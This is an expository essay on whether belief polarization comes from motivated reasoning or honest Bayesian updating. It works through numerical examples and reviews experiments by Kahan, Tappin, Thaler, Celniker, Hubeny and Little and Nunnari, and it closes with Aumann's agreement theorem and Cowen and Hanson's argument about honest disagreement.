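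Honest reasoners' beliefs can move in opposite directions only if another unknown affects the evidence by a route that bypasses the hypothesis. The same condition applies when their beliefs move toward each other, with the more confident person becoming less sure and the other surer. Many psychologists had assumed that this kind of convergence was sometimes rational but that divergence never was. Jern and colleagues proved that any structure of beliefs that allows one also allows the other.

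They used this result to reinterpret the death penalty experiment of Lord and colleagues. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, but also an 80% chance that most experts think it doesn't. Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters murder and an 80% chance that most experts think it does. Both assume that when the experts are right, a study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time. Both also assume that when the experts are wrong, their bias distorts the research so badly that a study is equally likely to reach either conclusion.

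Alice and Bob now read two studies with opposite results. On their assumptions, two studies would conflict 18% of the time if the experts were right and 50% of the time if they were wrong. The conflict is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, and Alice and Bob each think the experts probably side with the other.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deterrence at the start | 80% | 20% |
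| After a study that finds no deterrence | 67% | 7% |
| After a second study, which finds deterrence | 88% | 12% |

Each study moves them in the same direction, but they end up further apart than they started. Most of the changes the students reported followed this pattern.

Another of their models doesn't assume that anyone distrusts experts. In it, the effect of the death penalty may be very weak, weak, strong or very strong, and people see two studies, one pointing to a very weak effect and the other to a very strong one. Together the studies make the middle possibilities less likely. Someone who mostly expected a very strong effect treats the contrary study as a fluke and becomes surer that the death penalty works, while someone who mostly expected a very weak effect becomes surer that it doesn't.

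Jern and colleagues claim only that the data can't rule out either kind of reasoning, not that the students actually used it. The model with biased experts works only if people on each side think the experts are against them, and the experiment doesn't show whether they did. The models also don't explain why, in two similar studies, only people with strong opinions moved apart. When Jern and colleagues filled in their models with random probabilities, between 5% and 12% of the simulated cases produced divergence, which suggests that honest reasoners can polarize but usually won't.

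A single piece of evidence can divide people who start with different assumptions. In a 1991 study by Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that ended safely. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it wasn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have thought breakdowns were inevitable and judged safety by whether the plant contained this one. If the opponents thought that a safe plant would not break down, the breakdown itself was evidence against safety.

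Such models can justify only a limited amount of polarization. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that a standard Bayesian's present opinion must match her estimate of what she will rationally think later. Before Alice reads the two studies, she expects a 40% chance that they will conflict, which would raise her confidence to 88%. She also expects a 30% chance that both will find deterrence, which would raise it to 96%, and a 30% chance that neither will, which would lower it to 54%. These average 80%, where she started, so she cannot know in advance that the studies will strengthen her belief.

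Real people can often guess in advance which way their opinions will drift, for example when they move to a town where nearly everyone votes the same way. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that most theories that explain polarization as rational overlook this predictability. He thinks predictable polarization can still be rational, but only if we give up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

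### Memory, news and repetition

The beliefs of honest people with limited memories can move apart in predictable ways. Jern and colleagues mention several models, including one by Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2013), in which polarization comes from shortcuts that approximate the full Bayesian calculation. One shortcut is to remember what a piece of evidence seemed to show but forget how unclear it was.

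Suppose Ann and Ben both think a claim is 50% likely, and they see the same five reports. One clearly supports the claim and should double the odds, one clearly opposes it and should halve them, and the other three are ambiguous and should change nothing. Ann and Ben each make a reasonable guess about what an ambiguous report shows, based on whether they currently think the claim is more likely true or false, and then remember the report as if it had been clear.

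Ann sees the supporting report first, which takes her odds to 2 to 1. She then counts the three ambiguous reports as support and reaches 16 to 1. The opposing report comes last and brings her down to 8 to 1, or 89%. Ben sees the opposing report first and the supporting one last, and he finishes at 11%. With perfect memories, both would have finished at 50%. They mistakenly treat guesses that came from their opinions as new evidence for those opinions, and they can't correct this later because they no longer remember which reports were ambiguous.

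Ann and Ben saw the same reports, but according to a common theory of partisan bias, supporters of different parties know different things because they follow different news. The Association for Psychological Science describes this theory in *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* A newspaper that covers every crime by an immigrant and a newspaper that covers none can leave their readers with very different ideas of the crime rate, even if every story is true. Readers could correct for this by asking how the editors chose the stories, but Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, cite substantial evidence that people usually don't.

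It is less clear how much people's news differs. Tappin and Gadsby cite several studies suggesting that Americans' online political reading is less one-sided than many assume. People may also read one-sidedly because they trust different sources. Druckman and McGrath discuss a study by Feldman and colleagues in which people who were certain about global warming later used conservative media less. These people may have wanted to hear that they were right, or they may have been looking for sources they considered reliable.

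Repetition makes one-sided news more persuasive than it should be. Suppose a study doubles the odds of a claim. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 67% likely. If she reads about the study in five newspapers and mistakes the reports for five separate studies, she doubles her odds five times and reaches 97%. Another reader who makes the same mistake with an equally strong study against the claim falls to 3%. If they shared what they had read and realized there was only one study on each side, both should return to 50%. People are prone to mistaking repeated information for new information. In the IQ-test experiment described earlier, participants generally overestimated the chance that a second message contained anything new.

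Overconfidence of this kind also damages trust. If the believer in the bypass had started at 97% instead of 80%, the first negative column would have cut her trust in the columnist to 11% instead of 21%.

### Looking harder at the other side's evidence

Ann and Ben disagree because they saw the evidence in a different order, and many philosophers would count that as proof that something went wrong. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly (2008) compares two ways of responding to unwelcome evidence by asking whether the order of the evidence affects what a person ends up believing.

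The dogmatist reasons that if the death penalty deters murder, any evidence that it doesn't must be misleading, so he can ignore it. Kelly imagines such a person starting with no opinion and consulting two equally reliable authorities who disagree. He would believe whichever one he asked first, even if he went there first only because the office was nearer. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that contrary evidence can make a belief unjustified even if it was justified before, so the dogmatist can't use the belief to dismiss that evidence.

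Kelly observes that most people pay more attention to contrary evidence, so they aren't dogmatists in this sense. If you have good reason to think a conclusion is false, you also have reason to think that an argument for it contains a mistake, and looking for the mistake is a sensible use of your time. People are better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion. Once they have found a flaw, they know something relevant about the argument, whatever made them look. Kelly concludes that if justification depends on the evidence a person has, people who polarize in this way may still be justified in their beliefs. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) interprets him as arguing that the practice is practically rational.

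This is a good argument about where to look for mistakes, but a weaker defense of the resulting beliefs. Suppose there are ten studies on each side of a question, and four on each side have a hidden flaw. A supporter checks only the ten opposing studies and finds all four flaws. She now counts ten studies in her favor and six against. The flaws she found are real, but a full check would have left six studies on each side. An opponent with the same habit would count ten to six the other way.

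Kelly could answer that the two no longer have the same evidence, because each knows of flaws that the other doesn't. That is true, but each also knows that they scrutinized the studies selectively, and can correct for it. The supporter, for example, could avoid her error without checking another study by assuming that the ones she hasn't checked are about as flawed as the ones she has.

It also fails when the search would find a fault in almost any study. A determined critic who can raise an objection to nine out of ten sound studies learns almost nothing about a study by objecting to it.

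### Two explanations for the same data

Researchers can easily mistake any of these honest people for motivated reasoners. Little and Nunnari trace this problem, called observational equivalence, back to at least Koehler (1993) and build on a formal treatment by Little (2025).

In the village example, the well's owner and the neighbor who had thought lead very unlikely ended with the same belief. They would have agreed after any other test too, because a wish that divides the odds by four has the same effect as starting with odds four times lower. Asking people for their opinions before and after the test doesn't show whether a wish influenced them either, because nobody can tell whether a change of opinion was right without knowing how the person interpreted the evidence.

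Tappin and Gadsby reviewed the classic experiments and argue that this problem arises because the researchers randomly assigned the evidence each reader saw but not the reader's motives.

Most of these experiments also measure how people rate evidence, not how it changes their minds, and the ratings don't always match the changes in opinion. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, asked 124 students to read six arguments on each of three issues. The arguments were all in favor on one issue, all against on another, and mixed on the third. As in the classic studies, the students rated arguments higher when they already agreed with them. But on average their opinions moved toward whichever side the arguments supported, and mixed arguments did not polarize them.

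Other well-known results can also be explained without motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. Knowledge may have helped those Republicans defend what they wanted to believe, or they may have trusted climate scientists less. Between 2010 and 2014, Democrats came to support more action on climate change and Republicans less. The researchers who documented this shift took it as strong evidence of motivated reasoning, but the parties' leaders were also moving apart, and voters may have been following the leaders they trusted. Even backfire can result from honest reasoning, since someone who overhears advice meant for people with opposite interests may have good reason to do the reverse.

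Prior beliefs less obviously explain the experiments with invented medical tests, since people who got good results and people who got bad ones had started out with similar expectations. Tappin and Gadsby still don't accept these experiments as evidence against Bayesian reasoning. Ditto, who ran several of them, argues that bad news makes people think harder, so they come up with more explanations for the result. They are then less sure what it means, as a good Bayesian with those explanations in mind would be. But if people look for other explanations only when they dislike a result, their wishes have still influenced what they conclude.

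Observational equivalence doesn't show that people are honest Bayesians either. Tappin and Gadsby admit that a flexible enough Bayesian model can fit almost any data, so most of the classic results are weak evidence for both sides. Even Williams (2025), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, thinks the common replies to the criticism fail. He argues that progress requires a better theory of how group loyalty motivates biased reasoning. Experimenters can also create the motive themselves, as Qiao did by paying students more for one kind of urn.

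### Partisans who learn whom to trust

People who distrust the other party's supporters because they honestly expect them to be wrong should change their minds when they learn that those supporters are often right, while people who distrust them to protect their own identity should resist changing their minds. Lois, Tsakas and Riedl (2023) tested this in two experiments in *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*, and the published version, *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), reports three.

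In each round, Democrats and Republicans made an estimate, received information from a supporter of one of the parties and then revised their estimate. Feedback over many rounds let them learn which sources were reliable. At first they relied more on their own party's supporters, especially if they strongly disliked the other side. With experience this bias shrank and sometimes reversed, as participants came to rely on accurate sources whatever their party. They learned equally well on political and neutral topics. Paying them for accuracy made no difference, which suggests they were already trying to be accurate. They learned less well when it was harder to tell how reliable a source was.

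This is good evidence that partisans' initial distrust is open to correction. It rules out a motive strong enough to keep them from learning, but not a weaker one like the well owner's, which would also lose most of its influence after many rounds of clear feedback. Voters seldom get such quick, clear feedback about which side was right on questions like the effects of a tax cut.

Results are less encouraging when the feedback comes from fact-checkers. *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* reports two experiments with 735 participants, who judged political headlines from a reliable and an unreliable source, read a fact-check after each one and judged the headline again. Their beliefs about the headlines changed almost as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, though less so for politically charged ones. Their trust in the sources changed more slowly, particularly when they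 could see the source's politics or the fact-check went against their own side. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could distrust of the fact-checkers, since a fact-check is itself a report from a source.

### Where a prior belief comes from

Someone who attributes persistent disagreement to motivated reasoning can accept all of this and still ask where people's prior beliefs came from. The supporter in Little's example distrusted the newspaper more than a neutral reader did because he wanted to think well of a politician.

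In *Fact Polarization*, Burdea, Minozzi and Woon looked for the causes of such distrust. They asked people how many out of 100 Democrats, and out of 100 Republicans, had correctly judged whether certain statements were true, such as the claim that under half of state prisoners had been convicted of violent crimes. They chose statements on which the two parties were equally accurate, but participants still rated their own party about 9 percentage points more accurate than the other. The difference was largest among people with the coldest feelings toward the other party. The researchers found little consistent evidence that it came from knowing less about that party.

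This supports the idea that trust comes partly from feeling. But people may also dislike a party because they think it is badly wrong about the facts, in which case the distrust came first. And someone who wants the truth but knows little about the other party's supporters might use a feeling about them as a shortcut.

The reply can also be reversed, because a person may join a party after honestly judging its policies to be better, and only later come to want its claims to be true. Beliefs often have both wishes and honest judgments in their history. For anyone trying to change a person's mind now, the wishes that still influence it matter more than those that once shaped it. In the feedback experiments, good evidence about who was reliable reduced participants' distrust of the other party, whatever had first caused it.

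## Experiments that tell a motive from a prior belief

When Lord and colleagues switched a study's result from deterrence to no deterrence, they changed both whether a student would welcome the result and whether the student would expect it. To separate a motive from a prior belief, an experimenter has to change one without changing the other, or find a task where the prior belief can't make a difference. Researchers have tried at least five ways to do this.

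### Do better reasoners show less bias?

If honest mistakes keep people divided, people who reason well should make fewer of them and disagree less. But skill might make disagreement worse if people are divided by what they want to believe, because a skilled reasoner can find better excuses for believing it.

American surveys seem to support the second possibility. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) cites many in which the gap between Democrats and Republicans is wider among people with more education, numeracy or knowledge of science. The topics include climate change, fracking and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. But educated partisans may have heard more of what their own side says, so a survey can't show that skill made their reasoning more biased.

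Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested the idea with a hard problem about cause and effect, in which the most noticeable number can suggest the wrong answer. Suppose 200 patients who used a skin cream got better and 100 got worse, while 90 patients who didn't use it got better and 30 got worse. The 200 makes the cream look effective, but only 67% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 75% of those who didn't.

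Kahan's team gave participants the same data but told some that they came from a study of a skin-rash treatment and others that they came from a study of a gun-control ban. If limited skill causes the bias, the most numerate people should get both versions right and so agree about the ban. If people use their skill to protect their political group's views, the most numerate should disagree about the ban more than others do. The results matched the second prediction. Numerate participants did much better than others on the skin-rash version, but answers to the gun version split along political lines, and the split was wider among the most numerate.

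Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that numeracy increased it. A post by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a similar problem about immigration policy. Politics again affected the answers, but the most numerate people were no more polarized than the rest. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, did not find the numeracy effect in a large preregistered study. According to *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), Stagnaro and colleagues took the objections to earlier replications into account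 in 2023 and still did not find the effect. The evidence that politics affects how people read numbers is therefore stronger than the evidence that numeracy makes the problem worse.

Prior beliefs may explain even Kahan's original result without any motive. Someone who glances at the numbers and gets the answer she expected will probably stop there. If the answer surprises her, she may check it, and if she is numerate she will find her mistake. Numerate people who honestly expect gun bans to work could therefore answer the same problem differently from those who honestly expect them to fail.

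To separate motives from prior beliefs, Tappin and colleagues measured what each person believed beforehand. They showed 501 Americans 16 political statements, half favoring each party, such as a claim that only 10 cents of every dollar from the Clinton Foundation goes to charitable causes. Participants estimated how likely each statement was to be true, then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was correct two times out of three. Later they judged the statements again, and the researchers compared these answers with what Bayes' rule prescribes. A person who starts at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, and sees TRUE should double the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%.

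A politically biased person would go beyond the Bayesian answer when the signal favored their party and stop short of it when the signal didn't. The researchers measured skill with a seven-question test of whether people can resist an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong. High scorers ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. The correlation was modest when the researchers measured the distance in percentage points (τ = −.20) and weak when they measured it as a ratio (τ = −.06, not statistically significant).

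High scorers were close to the Bayesian answer for both good and bad news about their party, while low scorers overreacted to bad news and underreacted to good news. High scorers therefore responded more than low scorers to good news and less to bad news. This difference looks like the bias Kahan described, and without the Bayesian benchmark, a researcher would have concluded that skill increases bias.

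The second study is a little less reassuring. Beliefs generally fell short of the Bayesian answer. For each extra point on the test, the shortfall shrank by about 1.5 percentage points after favorable signals, but only by about 0.5 percentage points after unfavorable ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Tappin and colleagues don't think this means that more skilled people are more politically biased, but the result doesn't rule it out.

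A one-word signal also gives a clever person very little to argue with. Given a full argument, skilled people might criticize the other side's case more harshly, even if their final beliefs are no more biased. Tappin and colleagues point out that how people judge an argument can differ greatly from how it changes their beliefs. In Kunda's caffeine study, the heavy consumers who doubted the article still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

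### News that tells a Bayesian nothing

Tappin's participants knew how reliable the signal was. In ordinary life people have to judge reliability themselves, and Thaler's experiment in *The Fake News Effect* tests whether their wishes affect that judgment.

About 1,000 Americans estimated the numerical answers to factual questions on subjects such as crime under Barack Obama, refugees and violence, and racial discrimination by employers. For each question, they gave the median of their beliefs, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below that number. The message came either from True News, which is always right, or from Fake News, which is always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

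Suppose a participant answers 40 and thinks that the two sources are equally likely. By her own account, the truth is equally likely to be above or below 40, so there are four equally likely cases:

| Source | The answer is above 40 | The answer is below 40 |
|---|---|---|
| True News | Message: "above" (25%) | Message: "below" (25%) |
| Fake News | Message: "below" (25%) | Message: "above" (25%) |

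She receives the message "above" in two of the four cases, and True News sends it in one of those two, so the chance that the source is True News is still 50%. The same is true of "below". Her other beliefs about the topic don't change this, because she already took them into account when she chose 40.

With ordinary news, prior beliefs can justify trusting one message more than another. Suppose the message had been "above 30" and she had thought this 80% likely. Out of 100 such cases, True News would send that message in 40 and Fake News in 10, so she should be 80% sure that it came from True News. A partisan who trusts congenial news may only be reasoning in this way. Thaler instead built each message around the person's own median, so a Bayesian would trust both messages equally, while a motivated reasoner would put more trust in the one that suits their party.

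Participants thought that messages favoring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Participants trusted messages on neutral topics less than messages favoring their party and more than messages against it. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

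Thaler's model treats a wish as an imaginary signal, and a 9-point gap implies a weak one. If people would otherwise be at 50%, the gap puts them at about 54.5% for welcome messages and 45.5% for unwelcome ones. The wish therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.2 for welcome messages and divides them by about 1.2 for unwelcome ones. By comparison, the well owner's wish in the village example changed her odds by a factor of four.

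Even a weak bias can distort people's beliefs. Participants often revised their answers to the factual questions after these uninformative messages, and they were more likely to move away from the average answer than toward it. On the political topics, they also trusted Fake News that reinforced their mistakes more than True News that corrected them.

The experiment depends on people reporting their medians accurately, and a small error would produce the whole effect. Suppose a Republican answers 40 but really thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the truth is on the side that suits Republicans. Under Bayes' rule, he should then give a pro-Republican message a 54.5% chance of being true and the opposite message 45.5%, which is the gap Thaler found. People might make this mistake if they shade their answers toward the middle to look reasonable. Thaler checked whether people with lopsided beliefs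 who misreported their medians were driving the result, and found that they weren't. A motive is therefore the better explanation, though not the only possible one.

### Judging a study before knowing its result

Celniker's dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), reports four studies that tested 4,010 participants with more realistic material. Celniker and Ditto later published the studies in *Of preferences and priors* (2024).

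The first study was about capital punishment. Participants said how much they supported it and how well they thought it deterred violent crime. They then read how researchers had compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighboring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. Half of the participants rated the quality of the research before learning the result. The other half rated it after learning that the state with the death penalty had the lower murder rate in eight of the ten pairs. The rating questions were specific, such as whether ten pairs were enough and whether murder rates are a good measure of violent crime.

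People can't favor a study's result before they know it, but they can already judge its method. If supporters and opponents of the death penalty simply have different standards for research, they should disagree about the quality of the same study even at that point. If they disagree only after they learn the result, the result must be affecting their judgment.

A second study used a real experiment in which trigger warnings, notices that alert people to distressing content, had not reduced students' anxiety. The table shows how much the quality rating, on a 7-point scale, changed with each extra point of support for the death penalty or for trigger warnings.

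| Topic and result | Change in rating when people didn't know the result | Change in rating when people knew the result |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters murder | −0.02 | +0.26 |
| Trigger warnings don't reduce anxiety | +0.02 | −0.13 |

People's opinions had practically no effect on their ratings unless they knew the result. Those who knew it and disliked it rated the research lower. In the capital punishment study, people whose support was well below average rated the research 0.9 points lower if they knew the result. Strong supporters rated it only about 0.2 points higher, and that increase could be due to chance.

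One argument is that people may reasonably suspect a mistake when a result surprises them. Celniker replies that disliking a result doesn't make the sample smaller. He is right about sample size, since a study that compares murder rates in ten pairs of states has the same sample whatever it finds. His reply works less well for other questions he included in the same rating, such as how valid the results were.

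Even if the change in ratings is a bias, it may come from what people expect rather than what they want. Celniker counts both as bias, so he needed a further step to separate them. He treated support for a policy as a measure of preference and opinions about its effectiveness as a measure of prior belief, then estimated the influence of each while holding the other constant. In the capital punishment study, prior beliefs had a clear separate effect and preferences fell just short of one. In the trigger warning study, preferences had a separate effect and prior beliefs did not. Taking all four studies together, Celniker and Ditto conclude that preferences and prior beliefs independently biased people's judgments.

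The blinding is stronger evidence of bias than this result is that wishes cause it. In the first study, support for capital punishment and belief in its effectiveness correlated at .72, and Celniker measured each with a single question. If the question about effectiveness captured only part of what people believed about deterrence, the rest could look like an effect of preference. Some people also support the death penalty because they think murderers deserve it, and they may not care much whether it deters anyone.

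Whatever the cause, asking people to judge the method first affected how credible they later found the research. Among people whose support for capital punishment was well below average, those who rated the research before learning its result later found it 0.4 points more credible on a 7-point scale than those who rated it after learning the result.

### Teams assigned at random

A researcher can also give people a new motive. Kahan argued on the Cultural Cognition Project site that partisans have no meaningful prior beliefs about a completely new issue, so confirmation bias isn't a good explanation if they still judge information about it differently. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) went further by creating new groups in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*.

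Their two experiments had 1,411 participants in total. In the procedure described by the Association for Psychological Science, more than 600 Americans took a fake personality test. The researchers then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants judged whether statements were true, including the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

People were assigned to teams at random, so Team Spain and Team Greece should have known equally much about the two countries. The teams should have given similar answers if partisans accept different claims only because they have learned different things. But if wanting one's own side to look good is enough to produce the difference, each team should have more readily accepted claims that flattered its own side.

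Hubeny and his colleagues separated people's ability to tell true statements from false ones from their general willingness to accept a statement. Suppose a member of Team Spain accepts 70% of true statements and 40% of false ones when they flatter Spain, and 60% and 30% when they flatter Greece. The gap is 30 points in both cases, so he is equally good at telling true statements from false ones, but he accepts more of both when they flatter his own team. The researchers found this kind of shift even though the teams did not differ in what they had known beforehand.

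This is strong evidence that a group loyalty can affect people's answers without any difference in knowledge. It is less clear whether the loyalty changed what they believed. Someone who has no idea which country has more Nobel laureates has no reason not to back his own team, much as a survey respondent may give an expressive answer. The personality test might also have made some participants think the researchers expected them to side with their team. And a loyalty a few minutes old is a poor guide to the strength of a real one. Lifelong partisans presumably care more about their party than these participants cared about Greece, but they also know much more about the claims they judge.

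### Changing the order of the information

Thaler, Celniker and Hubeny mostly measured how people judge a source, a study or a statement. Little and Nunnari wanted to know whether motives affect the conclusions people draw from realistic political information. Nobody can say exactly how much a politician's endorsement should change a voter's mind, so they looked for a mistake they could recognize without knowing the right answer.

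They used the fact that order doesn't matter in Bayes' rule. Doubling the odds and then halving them gives the same result as halving and then doubling them. So a Bayesian who receives two pieces of information ends up with the same belief whichever comes first, even if one changes what the other means.

The order in which a motivated reasoner sees evidence can affect her conclusion. Suppose a Democrat is 50% sure that she would vote for a proposition. An endorsement from Democratic politicians doubles her odds, and a good argument against the proposition halves them. If she reads the argument first, she ends at 50%. But if she sees the endorsement first, she may dismiss the argument because she wants her party to be right, and end at 67%.

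In the first of two studies, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot propositions, including a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Because each proposition had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, the researchers could truthfully show participants either two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposition, either before or after the endorsements.

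The study reproduced several results often taken as signs of motivated reasoning. Participants rated arguments that fitted their own opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. An endorsement from their own party instead of the other one raised their support by about 12 percentage points, more than twice the effect of reading a favorable argument instead of an unfavorable one. But a voter who trusts her party's judgment would also respond to its endorsement. The study therefore tested whether endorsements had more influence when they came before the arguments. The estimated effect of coming first was slightly negative, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 1 point. Participants also showed no clear tendency to remember arguments better when the arguments matched an endorsement they had already seen.

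Little and Nunnari call this strong evidence against motivated processing in this setting. It is strong evidence only against a large bias, because the arguments changed support by just 4 to 5 points. Even if everyone who saw the endorsements first had ignored every unwelcome argument, the order effect would have been only about 2 points. The results rule out an effect that large, but people could have ignored a third of the unwelcome arguments without the study detecting it.

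The test also can't show why the endorsements were so influential. People who followed their party out of loyalty would do so whichever came first, and so would people who followed it because they trusted its judgment. Little and Nunnari also had to use propositions that partisans didn't already have strong feelings about, because they could hardly have found endorsements from both parties on each side of a question such as abortion.

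Their second study, also with 1,500 people, replaced party loyalty with a writing task. The researchers gave participants three propositions with no information about the parties and randomly assigned them to write an argument for or against each one. Participants could win a bonus if the research team found their argument more persuasive than another participant's. Some people learned their side before reading four short pieces of information about the proposition, and others learned it afterward.

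This time it mattered when people learned their side. Among those who learned it late, people who argued for a proposition ended up about 7 percentage points more likely to support it than people who argued against it. Among those who learned it early, the gap was nearly 12 points. The late group had read everything before they had a side, so selective reading can't explain their 7 points. The further 5 points are the evidence that having a side changed how people dealt with the information. Earlier experiments on bargaining and persuasion found similar order effects.

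Participants also reported their opinions after each piece of information, which helps show when the gap opened. Between the first piece and the fourth, people who knew their side moved about 2 points apart, roughly half of the order effect, although both groups were reading a similar mix. The rest may have arisen because people who learned their side early had two occasions to move toward it, once when they learned it and again when they wrote the argument. People who knew their side in advance were also slightly more likely to use the helpful information they had read. Little and Nunnari had not planned these analyses, and their planned test of whether people remembered helpful information better gave no clear result.

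The participants wanted to win a bonus and had no obvious reason to want ranked-choice voting to be a good idea. Someone who has to write an argument is right to look for material that will help, but he makes a mistake when he later judges the proposition as if he had read evenhandedly. This is a borderline case of motivated reasoning, because the directional goal was at first only about what to argue. If it became a goal about what to believe, it did so during the task.

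Little and Nunnari found little difference between strong and weak partisans in either study, and they tentatively conclude that the situation matters more than the person. They also suspect that politicians and activists, who spend much of their time arguing, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, but neither study included politicians.

### Where the results agree and conflict

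Thaler's messages and the random teams are the best evidence that a wish can affect judgment without help from a prior belief. Their weaknesses are different. Misreported medians might explain Thaler's result but not why Team Spain favored Spain, and no experimenter assigned Thaler's participants a side. Both results fit poorly with Kunda's idea that people can believe what they want only if they can build a plausible case for it. Thaler's messages gave no information about their source, and people with no idea who has won more Nobel Prizes have little to build a case from. A wish may be able to shift a belief slightly without a justification, even if a large shift requires one.

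These findings are harder to reconcile with the missing order effect for party endorsements. Neutral topics can't fully explain the difference, since Spain and Greece were neutral too. A more likely reason is that the claims about Spain directly flattered the team, while an argument against ranked-choice voting reflects badly on a party only if the reader first connects it to the party's endorsement. The order test could also have missed a bias as small as the one in Thaler's experiment. So the two results are compatible, but only if party loyalty has a modest influence on how people weigh ordinary policy arguments.

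Bias was also clearer when people had to judge more for themselves. Tappin's participants knew that the signal was right two times out of three, and their political bias was hard to detect. Thaler's had to decide whether to trust the source, Celniker's had to decide whether a study was any good, and both groups showed clear bias. Similarly, participants in the IQ-test experiment described earlier showed a small bias when judging whether a second message was new, but none when updating beliefs about their own scores. People's wishes may mainly affect how they judge quality and reliability, and outside a laboratory they are rarely given a number for either.

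The experiments don't support the claim that clever people are generally more biased. Tappin's results suggest that clever people handle simple evidence better, and most attempts to repeat Kahan's finding have failed. None of these experiments settles how clever people respond to a long, complicated argument they dislike.

All of these effects come from short experiments, and how much they matter outside them depends on whether they accumulate. If a wish multiplies someone's odds by 1.2 with each separate report, a belief that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one report and 86% after ten.

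## How much lasting disagreement motives explain

One theoretical argument seems to show that motives are behind all lasting disagreement. If honest people can't go on disagreeing once they know each other's opinions, then at least one person in every lasting disagreement wants something other than the truth.

### Aumann's theorem

The argument rests on a theorem that Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two Bayesians start with the same prior beliefs and then receive different information, their current estimates of an event's probability must be equal whenever those estimates are common knowledge. Something is *common knowledge* when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Two people who trust each other can make their estimates common knowledge by telling them to each other.

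Aumann gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every possible bias is equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, without describing their evidence, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Knowing each other's estimates isn't enough to make two people agree. In another example, adapted from Aumann, a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes in a row, and the question is whether it is in one of the end boxes. Ruth has learned which half of the row it is in, and Tom has learned whether it is in box 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The ball is in box 1, so Ruth's estimate is 1/2 and Tom's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate without being told, but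 they still disagree.

They agree once they tell each other their probabilities. Tom says 1/3, so Ruth learns that he has ruled out box 4. If she had known that the ball was in box 3 or 4, she would now drop to zero. She stays at 1/2, so Tom infers that the ball is in box 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 too.

Bayesians wouldn't need to talk for long, either. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes a result by Aaronson that the number of messages needed for near agreement depends on how close the two people want to get, not on how much they know. About a thousand bits, roughly a sentence or two of text, are enough for a 90% chance of coming within 10 percentage points of each other.

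### Cowen and Hanson's inference

Real arguments don't work this way. Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that neither of Aumann's Bayesians could predict whether the other's next estimate would be higher or lower than the one they had just given themselves. If Mary expected John to reply with a higher number, she should already have raised her own. Yet anyone watching the COVID debate could have predicted that Wilf's next estimate of the probability of a laboratory leak would be higher than Miller's.

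Cowen and Hanson conclude that people who keep disagreeing are not simply seeking the truth. This conclusion depends on the theorem's premises, and critics can question each one.

Nobody is a perfect Bayesian. Cowen and Hanson reply that a "rational core" would be enough, like a chief executive who treats reports from unreliable staff as data and corrects for their biases. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes newer agreement theorems that replace perfect Bayesian reasoning with forms of calibration. Roughly, a person is calibrated if the things she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But even calibration is hard to achieve, and an overconfident person can fall short of it without being motivated to reach any particular conclusion.

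Estimates are rarely common knowledge in the strict sense, but small doubts about what the other person thinks can justify only small disagreements. A harder problem is that people doubt each other's reasoning. Lederman (2015) shows in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof also requires common knowledge that both people share a prior and update on it correctly. Aumann remarked that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors. Wilf can think that the judges overrated the market evidence without thinking them dishonest. Cowen and Hanson would answer that he should suspect himself of such errors just as readily.

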